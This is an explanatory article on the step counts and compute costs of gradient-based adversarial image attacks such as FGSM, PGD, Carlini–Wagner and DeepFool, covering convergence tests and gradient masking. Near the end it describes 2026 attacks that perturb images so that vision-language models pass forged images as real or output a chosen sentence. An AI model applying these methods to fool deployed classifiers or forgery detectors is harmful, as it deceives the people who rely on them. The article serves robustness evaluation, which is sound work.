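# How many steps and how much compute gradient-based image attacks need

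## How a gradient-based attack changes an image

An image classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each label in a fixed list from a picture's pixel values. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make that prediction wrong, even when a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the array of numbers added to the original a perturbation. In a gradient-based attack, a program calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's error, adjusts all the pixel values slightly in the direction that increases the error, and usually repeats this many times.

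Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to the weakness in deep networks, computed the perturbation with a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to supply examples for training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a single step. The number of steps has since risen again, and Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, report that robustness tests usually use 20, 50 or even 100.

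### The attacker's problem

Let $x$ be the image, written as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ = 3,072. In 8-bit storage, each value takes one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart. Let $y$ be the true label and $\delta$ the perturbation. Every value in the attacked image $x+\delta$ must also be between 0 and 1.

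The loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It is typically the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

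The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel value increases. The loss therefore rises if an attack slightly increases a pixel value whose number is positive or slightly decreases one whose number is negative.

The perturbation limit, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change an attack may make to an image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The limit is meaningful only with a stated norm, which is the way of measuring the change. Four norms are common. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values changed, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the $\ell_\infty$ or maximum norm is the largest change to any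 single value. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of 0.031 in the maximum norm and 1.74 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that covers 102 attack implementations, sort gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-limit attack looks for the highest loss within a given limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

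A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error at all:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the network mislabels } x+\delta$$

Researchers score fixed-limit and minimum-norm attacks differently. For a fixed-limit attack, they report either the attack success rate, which is the share of images on which the attack achieves its aim, or robust accuracy, which is the share that the network still classifies correctly. These two rates sum to one only if images that the network misclassified before the attack count as successes, as they do for Cinà and colleagues. For a minimum-norm attack, researchers usually report the mean or median size of the perturbation. A success rate at a limit of 8/255 is not directly comparable with a median perturbation size.

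Authors use the word "budget" for two separate limits, which causes some confusion. The perturbation limit, $\epsilon$, restricts how far the attacker may move the image, and the compute budget restricts how many passes, operations or seconds the attacker may use to do so.

To obtain the gradient, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning the network's weights or software that returns gradients computed from them. An attacker without it can run the same procedure on a surrogate model, one to which they do have white-box access, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was optimised on is said to transfer. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried both methods on a CIFAR-10 network they had hardened by adversarial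 training, that is, by training it on attacked images. Seven steps computed on the network itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, while seven steps computed on an independently trained copy cut it only to 64.2%.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues rests on a linear approximation. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

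If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. That gives the whole attack in one line:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Tiny changes to pixel values can have a large effect because their effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$ while changing each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. With the same $\epsilon$ and average weight magnitude, it therefore shifts the output 49 times as much for a 224-by-224 colour image as for a 32-by-32 one.

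For logistic regression, the linear formula is exact, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the allowed region. For a deep network, the formula is an approximation that gets worse further from the original image, so one step is often not enough. One step can still do a lot of damage to an undefended model. Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, though with a generous limit of 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed and does not produce the smallest possible perturbation.

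Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took the obvious next step of applying FGSM repeatedly with a small step size $\alpha$, cutting back any pixel value that strayed outside the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random starting point. Under the maximum norm the loop runs as follows:

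1. Random start. Add to each pixel value a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, giving $x_0$.
2. Gradient. Run the network on the current image $x_t$, compute the loss, and propagate it back to the pixels: $g_t = \nabla_x L(x_t, y)$.
3. Signed step. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient: $x' = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_t)$.
4. Projection. Bring every value back to the nearest point that is both within $\epsilon$ of the original and a valid pixel value. The result is $x_{t+1}$.
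5. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

PGD is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it performs descent on the negative of the loss. It differs from one large step in line 2, where the program recomputes the gradient at each new position, so a pixel value that increased at first can decrease later. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and takes steps that reduce it, which requires the same amount of compute.

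Lines 3 and 4 change for other norms. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) writes the general update as a step along the steepest unit-length direction, followed by projection onto the allowed region. For the $\ell_2$ norm, this means dividing the gradient by its length before the step, then shrinking the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer.

Suppose an attack has a limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and no random start. If a pixel value is stored as 120 and its gradient stays positive, the first four steps move it to 122, 124, 126 and 128, which is the edge of the allowed region. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. A value that started at 250 would move to 252 and 254 and then stop at 255, the brightest level. A pixel therefore needs at least four steps to use its full allowance of 8, and in general the minimum is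 $\epsilon/\alpha$, rounded up. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel takes longer to reach the edge or never does. This minimum does not determine when the attack succeeds, because the network may misclassify the image after the first step or still classify it correctly after the hundredth.

Researchers have generally used more steps than this minimum. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ in levels. For a limit of 8, this gives ten steps, although eight would be enough to reach the edge. They describe the rule as a heuristic for reaching the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Mądry and colleagues used the step size of the worked example on CIFAR-10, with seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test.

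The random start affects how many steps a pixel value needs to reach the edge of its allowed range. A value that starts at the bottom has 16 levels to cross, and seven steps of 2 cover only 14. If the gradient pointed upwards throughout, about one value in eight would start too low to reach the top in seven steps, but all of them could reach it in eight. The hardened network's robust accuracy was 56.1% after a single FGSM step, 50.0% after seven steps of the iterative attack and 45.8% after twenty.

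Attacks called "PGD" can differ in some of these details. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, lets the user switch off the random start. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library, treats Kurakin's method as the special case of PGD with the maximum norm and no random start. Hou and colleagues give a generic loop that starts at the original image and uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. The distance covered in one step then depends on the size of the gradient, so the four-step minimum no longer applies. The description "20-step PGD" is therefore not enough to work out how far the image could have moved.

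### What a step costs

Six units are in use for the cost of an attack:

- Steps, or iterations: the number of updates to the perturbation.
- Passes: the number of times the program runs the network on an image (forward passes) and computes a gradient with respect to that image (backward passes).
- Operations: the additions and multiplications that those passes require. A TFLOP is a trillion of them, used here as an amount of work and not as a speed.
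- Elapsed time: seconds by the clock on stated hardware. Time spent on a single image is optimisation time.
- Memory: the most data that the processor must hold at once.
- Training time: time spent optimising something reusable, such as one perturbation that works on many images or a second network that generates perturbations.

The same attacks can rank differently depending on which of these units is used. Even operations and elapsed time can be converted only roughly, because chips rarely run at full speed. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommends assuming 30% of peak speed for large language models and 40% for other models when estimating a training run's compute from processor time.

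Each step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, so twenty steps take twenty of each. Checking whether the final image fools the network takes one more forward pass. The total number of operations depends partly on the number in a backward pass, which differs between attacking and training.

Take a layer that multiplies $N$ inputs by an $N \times N$ table of weights, $y = Wx$, where $x$ and $y$ now stand for the layer's input and output. The forward pass needs $N^2$ multiplications, each with an addition. On the way back, the layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, $\bar{y}$, and there are two things one might compute from it:

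$$\bar{x} = W^\top \bar{y} \qquad\qquad \bar{W} = \bar{y}\, x^\top$$

The backward pass can compute two gradients at each layer. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is needed to continue to the layer below, and the gradient with respect to the weights is needed to update them. Each takes another $N^2$ operations. Training requires both, so its backward pass takes about twice as much compute as its forward pass. An attack keeps the weights fixed and requires only the input gradient, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as its forward pass. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives this count for fine-tuning language models, where most weights are also frozen, and the same arithmetic applies to image attacks.

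Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing for machine learning, counted operations layer by layer and checked the result with profiling software. It found that when deep networks are trained in large batches, the backward pass takes nearly twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the first layer, the two passes take the same number, because training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the image. An attack needs that gradient but not the weight gradients, so the backward pass takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass in every layer.

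This saving depends on how the program is set up. PyTorch, a software library, still computes a valid gradient for the image when the user freezes every weight, as a reply in the forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False* confirms. An attacker who forgets to freeze the weights and requests all gradients at once does as much computation as in training, even though the attack never uses the weight gradients. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so an attack step uses more memory than a plain prediction. The program can discard those results after each step, so a hundred-step attack needs no more memory than a ten-step one.

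An ordinary prediction takes one forward pass, an attack step takes about as much compute as two, and a training step about as much as three. Twenty attack steps therefore take as much compute as about 40 predictions, and a hundred steps as much as about 200, which is the range Hou and colleagues give. They also say adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes around ten times as much compute as normal training. The ratio should be somewhat lower when counted in operations, because ten attack steps and one training step take as much compute as about 23 forward passes, nearly eight times the 3 for a normal training step. Treating every forward and backward pair as equal gives a ratio of eleven, which is closer to their figure.

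Plain PGD uses two passes per step, but some other attacks don't. The minimum-norm method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, 50% more than PGD. Restarts multiply the compute further, since each one repeats the whole loop from a new random point. In their most expensive test on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 2,000 steps per image, which takes about as much compute as 4,000 predictions.

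## When an attack has converged

Twenty, fifty and a hundred steps are round numbers that people chose. Researchers usually defend such a choice by saying that the attack had converged by then, which suggests that more steps would have changed nothing. They use the word for four events, which can happen at very different points in the same run:

- The loss on an image stops rising.
- The attacked image becomes nearly stationary within the allowed region, so that no small permitted change would raise the loss noticeably.
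- The success rate over a whole dataset stops rising.
- The program halts because the network has just misclassified the image for the first time.

### One run, four step counts

The numbers below are invented. They describe a fixed-limit attack on one image and its success rate on 1,000 images that the network originally classified correctly. The "possible gain" column estimates how much the loss on the single image could still rise, using a measure that the next subsection explains.

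| Step | Loss on the image | Prediction | Possible gain | Success rate, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | correct | 0.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 1.9 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.60 | wrong | 1.4 | 62% |
| 20 | 2.00 | wrong | 0.8 | 76% |
| 30 | 2.01 | wrong | 0.7 | 82% |
| 50 | 2.30 | wrong | 0.3 | 87% |
| 60 | 2.60 | wrong | 0.005 | 90% |
| 70 | 2.60 | wrong | 0.004 | 92% |
| 80 | 2.60 | wrong | 0.004 | 93.5% |
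| 90 | 2.60 | wrong | 0.004 | 94% |

A program that halts at the first success stops after 4 steps. If it instead checks every ten steps and stops once the loss has risen by less than 1% since the last check, it stops at step 30, during a pause in the rise, and misses the later rise to 2.60. It stops at step 60 if it waits until the possible gain is below 0.01, and at step 90 if it waits until the success rate has gained less than one percentage point since the last check. At two passes per step, these rules take between 8 and 180 passes for the same image.

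The step count that matters depends on the attack's purpose. Someone who wants one wrong answer from a network whose gradients they can read has no reason to go past step 4. Stopping at the first success is less safe on a surrogate model, because an image that succeeds or converges there can still fail on the real target. A researcher measuring robustness needs the later figures, since stopping every image at step 30 would give a robust accuracy of 18%, compared with 6% at step 90. A minimum-norm attack must continue after its first success to keep shrinking the perturbation.

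Stopping at the first success also makes the average step count misleading, because the same attack could fairly be described as taking 18 steps or 90. If the success rates in the table rise evenly between rows, the attack would use about 18 steps per image on average, but 60 of the 1,000 images would still resist after all 90 steps.

Signs of convergence inside the network can appear even sooner. Hou and colleagues measured how much the intermediate results of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier changed from one attack step to the next. At the last of the 18 layers they recorded, the relative change fell from 38.5% to 19.8%, then 10.0% and 8.1%. They conclude that much of the computation in an iterative attack is redundant, but they found that just cutting the number of steps weakened the attack substantially. Changes of a few per cent per step can add up over dozens of steps.

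### How much the loss could still rise

The size of the gradient is a poor test of whether an attack has finished. At the edge of the allowed region the gradient can be large even though every move it recommends is forbidden. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that takes the edge into account, the first-order stationary condition. For the maximum norm it is

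$$c = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle \delta' - \delta,\; g \rangle = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g \rangle$$

Here $\delta$ is the current perturbation, $g$ is the gradient at the attacked image, $\|g\|_1$ is its $\ell_1$ norm, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The measure is the largest rise in the loss that the linear approximation predicts for any move within the limit.

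The largest linear gain from the original image is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, by the argument behind FGSM. The current perturbation already accounts for $\langle \delta, g \rangle$ of that, and the measure is the difference, $\epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g \rangle$. It can't be negative, because no entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The attack computes $g$ for its next step anyway, so the measure takes no additional pass.

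Take an image with only two pixel values and a limit of 0.03. Suppose that the attack has reached $\delta = (0.03, -0.01)$ and that the gradient there is $g = (4, -2)$. Then

$$c = 0.03 \times (4 + 2) - \big(0.03 \times 4 + (-0.01) \times (-2)\big) = 0.18 - 0.14 = 0.04$$

The 0.04 comes entirely from the second value, because the first has already reached the edge its gradient points to. The second could still move down by 0.02, and its slope is 2, which gives 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. If it makes that move and the gradient stays the same, the measure falls to 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. If the second gradient entry instead flips to +2 after the move, the value is 0.06 away from the edge its gradient now points to, and the measure rises to 0.06 × 2 = 0.12. The measure can therefore rise as well as fall during a run.

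The convergence measure is zero when every pixel either has a zero gradient or is already at the limit of its allowed range in the direction of its gradient. If the measure is zero and no gradient entry is zero, the image is at a corner of the allowed region and any sufficiently small permitted change lowers the loss, so the image is at a local maximum. If the whole gradient is zero, the image could be at a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, or on a flat stretch.

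Even a true local maximum may not be the highest point within the limit, so attackers restart from other random points. A value of zero also doesn't mean that the attack succeeded, since the network may still give the right answer at the maximum. An attack can also succeed before it converges. The one in the table had already succeeded at step 4, when the measure was at its highest.

The formula also doesn't account for the limits of brightness. A value stored as 250 can rise only to 255, so with a limit of 8 levels it can increase by only 5. The formula still includes the other 3, so the measure can stay above zero even when no permitted move is left.

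Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an adversarially trained, eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. They attacked the test images with ten PGD steps and sorted the results into 20 groups by the measure, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy, and both relations were roughly linear. They also tracked 20 randomly chosen images at each step. The measure fell steadily towards zero, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. A fixed threshold therefore makes more sense for this measure than for the loss, since a loss of 2 may be the most an attack can reach on one image but only half of what it can reach on another.

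Training experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that extra steps can be wasted. They trained networks against attacks of 10 to 40 steps, each a sixth of the perturbation limit, and the finished networks were about equally robust. Twelve steps of that size can cross the whole allowed range from any starting point. Early in training, well-converged attacks were even harmful. The final network was more robust when a single FGSM step replaced the ten-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes through the training data. They then designed a training method that stops attacking each image once its convergence measure is below a threshold, and lowered the threshold to zero as training went on.

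*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), which concerns a variant of adversarial training, treats a measure that stays high after many steps as a sign of a rugged loss surface, and supports this with the case of a single pixel value. If the value has taken enough steps to have reached the edge of its range but the measure is still above zero, the gradient must have changed direction on the way. Otherwise the value would be at the edge and the measure would be zero. In a real image with thousands of values, a few reversals are expected, so a measure slightly above zero proves little.

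### Two longer attacks from 2018

An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial image exists, but a failed one may just have stopped too early. Two evaluations from 2018 illustrate the difference. Their accuracy figures are for networks of that time and are no guide to current defences.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, built filters into a classifier to suppress the noise that perturbations cause in its intermediate results. They trained it on images attacked with 30 PGD steps, then tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. The test attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label for each image and could change pixel values by at most 16 brightness levels. The network classified 55.7% of the images correctly under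 a ten-step attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack.

The two tests also differed in step size, with the ten-step attack moving each value by 1.6 levels per step and the 2,000-step attack moving it by 1. Both started from a random point within the limit. Ten steps of 1.6 cover only 16 of the 32 levels between the two edges, so about half of the values would not reach an edge even if the gradient never changed sign. The short attack was therefore limited by distance as well as by how often it could change direction, and we can't tell from the two accuracies how much each mattered.

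At two passes per step, the longer test takes about as much compute as 200 million predictions for the full validation set, compared with one million for the ten-step test. This 200-fold increase lowered the measured accuracy by 13.1 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues compared their ten-step result with an earlier figure of 27.9% from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018). Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to produce similar logits, or raw scores, for an image and its attacked copy. Kannan and colleagues claimed the best accuracy to date under white-box attack. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet models from the public code release in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

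The evaluation code in that release ran 20 PGD steps by default. Engstrom and colleagues found that 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With a perturbation limit of 16/255 and random target labels, the network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned the target label to 98.6%. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%.

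Extra steps can't be credited with the whole fall from 27.9% to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figure came from different models, which they had not released. Xie and colleagues also describe the 27.9% as a ten-step result on Inception-v3, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network, which is a different design. The cleanest evidence about step count is the change from 20 to 100 steps on the released model, but Engstrom and colleagues describe its effect without giving the two accuracies.

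They also compared the network defended with logit pairing to one trained in the ordinary way. The attack generally needed more steps on the defended network, but at the full limit both networks had roughly 0% accuracy. A tester who stopped after 20 steps could easily have mistaken the delay for robustness.

### When the gradient gives no guidance

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why the attack had slowed. Near the original image, the defended network sometimes had a lower and bumpier loss surface than the ordinary one. Another group reached a similar diagnosis later that year in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). The general problem is called gradient masking. Adversarial images exist within the perturbation limit, but the gradient does not lead to them because the loss is flat or changes erratically around the starting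 image.

Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A stored value of 118 becomes 112. Raising it to 119 still gives 112, so the loss is flat there and the gradient is zero. But raising it to 121 gives 128, so an attacker who changes the stored value by 3 levels changes the value the network receives by 16.

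PGD can't find this change if it starts from the original image, because the gradient there is zero, so its sign is also zero and the image never moves. The attack still looks converged, since the loss isn't rising, the stationarity measure is zero and the success rate is constant, all from step 0. Running it for 2,000 steps would give the same result as running it for one. The attacker has to change the method. Xie and colleagues note that one can approximate the gradient of processing that has no useful gradient. For the rounding defence, the program could compute the backward pass as if the rounding were absent.

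A very confident network can have the same effect. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks along with the probabilities of the wrong labels. Once the computer rounds those probabilities to zero, the gradient is also zero, and the signed step doesn't change the image.

Carlini and colleagues (2019) and Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, both offer checks for attacks that fail in ways like these. Some tests follow directly from what a working attack must be able to do:

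- Raise the perturbation limit. At 0.5 in the maximum norm, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey picture one label, so with ten equally common labels it can be right at most 10% of the time. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack is at fault.
- Compare the attack with a single step. Many small steps should do at least as well as FGSM at the same limit. If they do worse, the gradients along the way are probably misleading.
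- Compare it with images made on a surrogate. An attacker who can read the target's gradients should not do worse than one who can't. The direct and transferred attacks of Mądry and colleagues came out in the expected order.
- Add steps and random restarts. If the success rate rises, the earlier run had not converged.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest plotting the loss as a further check. They moved an image along two directions, the sign of its gradient and a random pattern of pluses and minuses, and drew the loss at each point as a surface. They also plotted the loss at every step of an attack and marked where it first succeeded. This plot makes it easy to tell a slow attack from one that has stopped making progress.

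These tests can reveal that an attack is broken, but passing them doesn't prove that the network is robust. The attack may still have missed adversarial images that a different loss or starting point would have found.

### Two attacks from 2026

Convergence is just as hard to determine in recent attacks on vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. In *JECA²*, Qian (2026) attacked a model that examines photographs for signs of forgery and explains its verdict in words. The attack tries to make the model declare forged images real, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each iteration takes one PGD step on the pixels and then adjusts the numbers that represent the text prompt inside the model, so this is more than an image attack. Because the attack has a target answer, it lowers its loss instead of raising it.

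On 500 validation images, the success rate was about 55% after 20 steps, 82.9% after 60, 85.8% after 80 and 87.2% after 100. Qian describes the rate as stable from about step 60, where it had reached 95.1% of its value at step 100. That percentage depends on the length of the run. In a separate test of run lengths, Qian reports a success rate of 88.5% after 200 steps, and the rate at step 60 is 93.7% of that. An even longer run might lower the percentage further.

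The attack looks less converged when the same results are expressed as the share of forgeries the model still caught. That share fell by a quarter between steps 60 and 100, from 17.1% to 12.8%. It fell further to 11.5% at step 200, but this drop of 1.3 points may be chance, since the success rate in Qian's main test, which used a larger set of images, had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across five random seeds.

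The loss for the pixel updates fell from 2.34 to 0.41 over the first 60 steps and only to 0.38 over the next 40, which would have suggested stopping at step 60. But the success rate rose 4.3 points over those last 40 steps. The success rate can rise while the average loss barely falls, because an image close to the boundary between two verdicts needs only a tiny change to cross it. Qian, however, attributes most of the late improvement to the prompt updates, so the results do not show that the pixel updates alone needed 100 steps.

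Elsewhere in the same paper, Qian tests a variant that has to estimate which part of the picture is forged, and counts a run as converged if its loss has fallen by more than 80% after 100 steps. With the basic version of this variant, 65% of the runs converged and 72.3% of the attacks succeeded. With three measures added to stabilise the estimate, 95% converged and 81.5% succeeded. If both rates refer to the same images, at least 7.3% of attacks in the basic version succeeded without converging, and at least 13.5% in the stabilised version converged without succeeding.

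An attack that has succeeded can also fail again at a later step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, optimised images to make a vision-language model return a chosen sentence. For five samples, they plotted the loss under PGD and under a variant that adds momentum, both with a fixed step size. The loss fell normally at first, but after 100 to 200 steps it began to swing widely, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Five samples are too few to estimate how common this is.

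Signed steps of fixed size make such swings likely, because the steps don't shrink as the gradient does. If a pixel value starts at 120, the attack does best at 125, and each step moves the value by 2, it goes to 122, 124 and 126, then alternates between 124 and 126. When thousands of values overshoot together, the loss can rise and fall sharply. Wang, Liu and colleagues adopted the obvious remedy of reducing the step size during the run.

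The reported success rate depends on which image the program keeps. If it keeps the last one, an attack of 200 steps may score lower than the same attack stopped at 150. If it saves the first successful image, or the successful image with the best loss, the success rate cannot fall as steps are added. Saving an image takes very little memory, and the next step's forward pass already gives the prediction needed to check for success. Two papers that both report "200 steps of PGD" may differ in which image they keep, and their success rates are then not comparable.

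## Why some attacks need fewer steps than others

If a network's loss were linear in the image, one step would be enough. The gradient $g$ would be the same everywhere, and FGSM would raise the loss by the most that a maximum-norm limit of $\epsilon$ allows:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i g_i\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\|g\|_1$$

A single full-size step is enough to attack logistic regression, because the model's loss always rises with a linear function of the pixels. A second step would follow the same gradient direction and leave the image where it was, already at the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and one step with a limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

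### How curvature adds steps

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, and this curvature is what makes further steps worthwhile. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, an attack may change each by up to 8 brightness levels, and changes of $u$ and $v$ levels give a loss of

$$L(u,v) = 1 + 0.05u + 0.015v - 0.005uv$$

The last term supplies the curvature. The slope in $v$ is $0.015 - 0.005u$, so it turns negative once $u$ passes 3.

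FGSM uses only the slopes at the starting point. Both are positive, so it raises both values by 8. The linear formula predicts a loss of 1.52 there, but the actual loss is 1.20. The highest loss within the limit is 1.60, at $u = 8$ and $v = -8$. An attack that moves each value by 2 levels and then recomputes the gradient gets there in eight steps:

| Step | $u$ | $v$ | Slope in $u$ | Slope in $v$ | Loss |
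|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.03 | −0.005 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.04 | −0.015 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 8 | −8 | 0.09 | −0.025 | 1.60 |

With steps of 8 levels, the attack needs three steps, and the loss after each is 1.20, 1.40 and 1.60. Large steps are quicker here because the best point is a corner of the allowed region. If the best point were in the interior, large steps would jump back and forth across it.

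A smaller perturbation limit also reduces the number of steps. Let $H_{ij}$ be the rate at which the slope for value $i$ changes as value $j$ moves. For a quadratic loss such as this one, a single signed step is certain to be optimal if

$$|g_i| > \epsilon \sum_j |H_{ij}| \quad \text{for every } i$$

because no slope can then change sign anywhere within the limit. In the example the condition holds for any limit below 3 levels.

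Hou and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between attack steps on two CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. At the layer where the ordinary network's gradient varied most, it changed by 64% to 77% of its size at each of ten steps. At the same layer in the adversarially trained network, it changed by 27% at first and about 20% afterwards. They conclude that gradients settle quickly, but in the ordinary network this is true of only some layers. The smaller changes in the adversarially trained network suggest that its loss is closer to linear along the attack's path, so each gradient stays useful for more steps.

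### How the main methods spend their steps

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label. Its optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps, which allows longer steps in better directions. The attack has no fixed number of steps, and it repeats the whole optimisation for several weights. Goodfellow and colleagues say it reliably finds adversarial images.

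FGSM (2014) reduced the computation to one forward and one backward pass. It worked best where the linear approximation was most accurate. On MNIST, with the same perturbation limit of 0.25, it caused an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper maxout network. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (2016) repeats FGSM, taking ten steps at a limit of 8 intensity levels.

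DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, is a minimum-norm attack that calculates how far to jump. Let $m$ be the lead of the current label's score over a rival's, and $w$ the gradient of that lead. If the lead were linear in the image, the shortest perturbation that removes it would be

$$\delta = -\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

which has length $m/\|w\|_2$. A lead of 2 and a gradient of length 4 give a jump of 0.5. If curvature leaves a lead of 0.3 and the new gradient has length 3, the next jump is 0.1. DeepFool repeats this for the nearest rival label until the prediction changes, and its inventors reported that it usually took fewer than three iterations. Each iteration is expensive, however, because the attack needs a gradient for every rival label it considers. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, where most of the CIFAR-10 networks had defences, one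 library's version used 269 forward passes and 1,341 backward passes.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) went in the opposite direction and spent far more steps to get smaller perturbations. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ is positive while the network is still right and zero once a wrong label leads. If the penalty weight $c$ is too small, the optimiser shrinks the perturbation and ignores the label. If it is too large, the perturbation stays bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs Adam, a standard optimiser, once for each of several values of $c$ and narrows them down by binary search. Cinà and colleagues found that most implementations default to 10,000 steps per run. With nine values of $c$, for example, that would make 90,000 steps, or 180,000 passes, for one image. The extra work allowed the attack to break defensive distillation, a defence that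 had withstood earlier methods.

The number of steps in a "Carlini–Wagner attack" varies widely between papers and can vary within one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) optimised the same objective for 100 iterations in one set of tests and for 10 to 40 in another. The number of backward passes per step also varies. Some implementations compute the gradients of two scores separately and subtract them, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the scores first gives the same gradient in one pass.

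The decoupled direction and norm attack, DDN (2019), removes the search over $c$. It uses the gradient only to set the direction of the perturbation. At each step, it shortens the perturbation by 5% if the image already fools the network and lengthens it by 5% otherwise. Halving the length takes at least 14 steps, since $0.95^{14}$ is about 0.49. Rony and colleagues reported perturbations comparable to Carlini and Wagner's after as few as 100 steps.

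Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms in 2021 with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). It first makes a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, as DeepFool does. It then grows or shrinks the allowed region around the original image by a percentage that gets smaller during the run.

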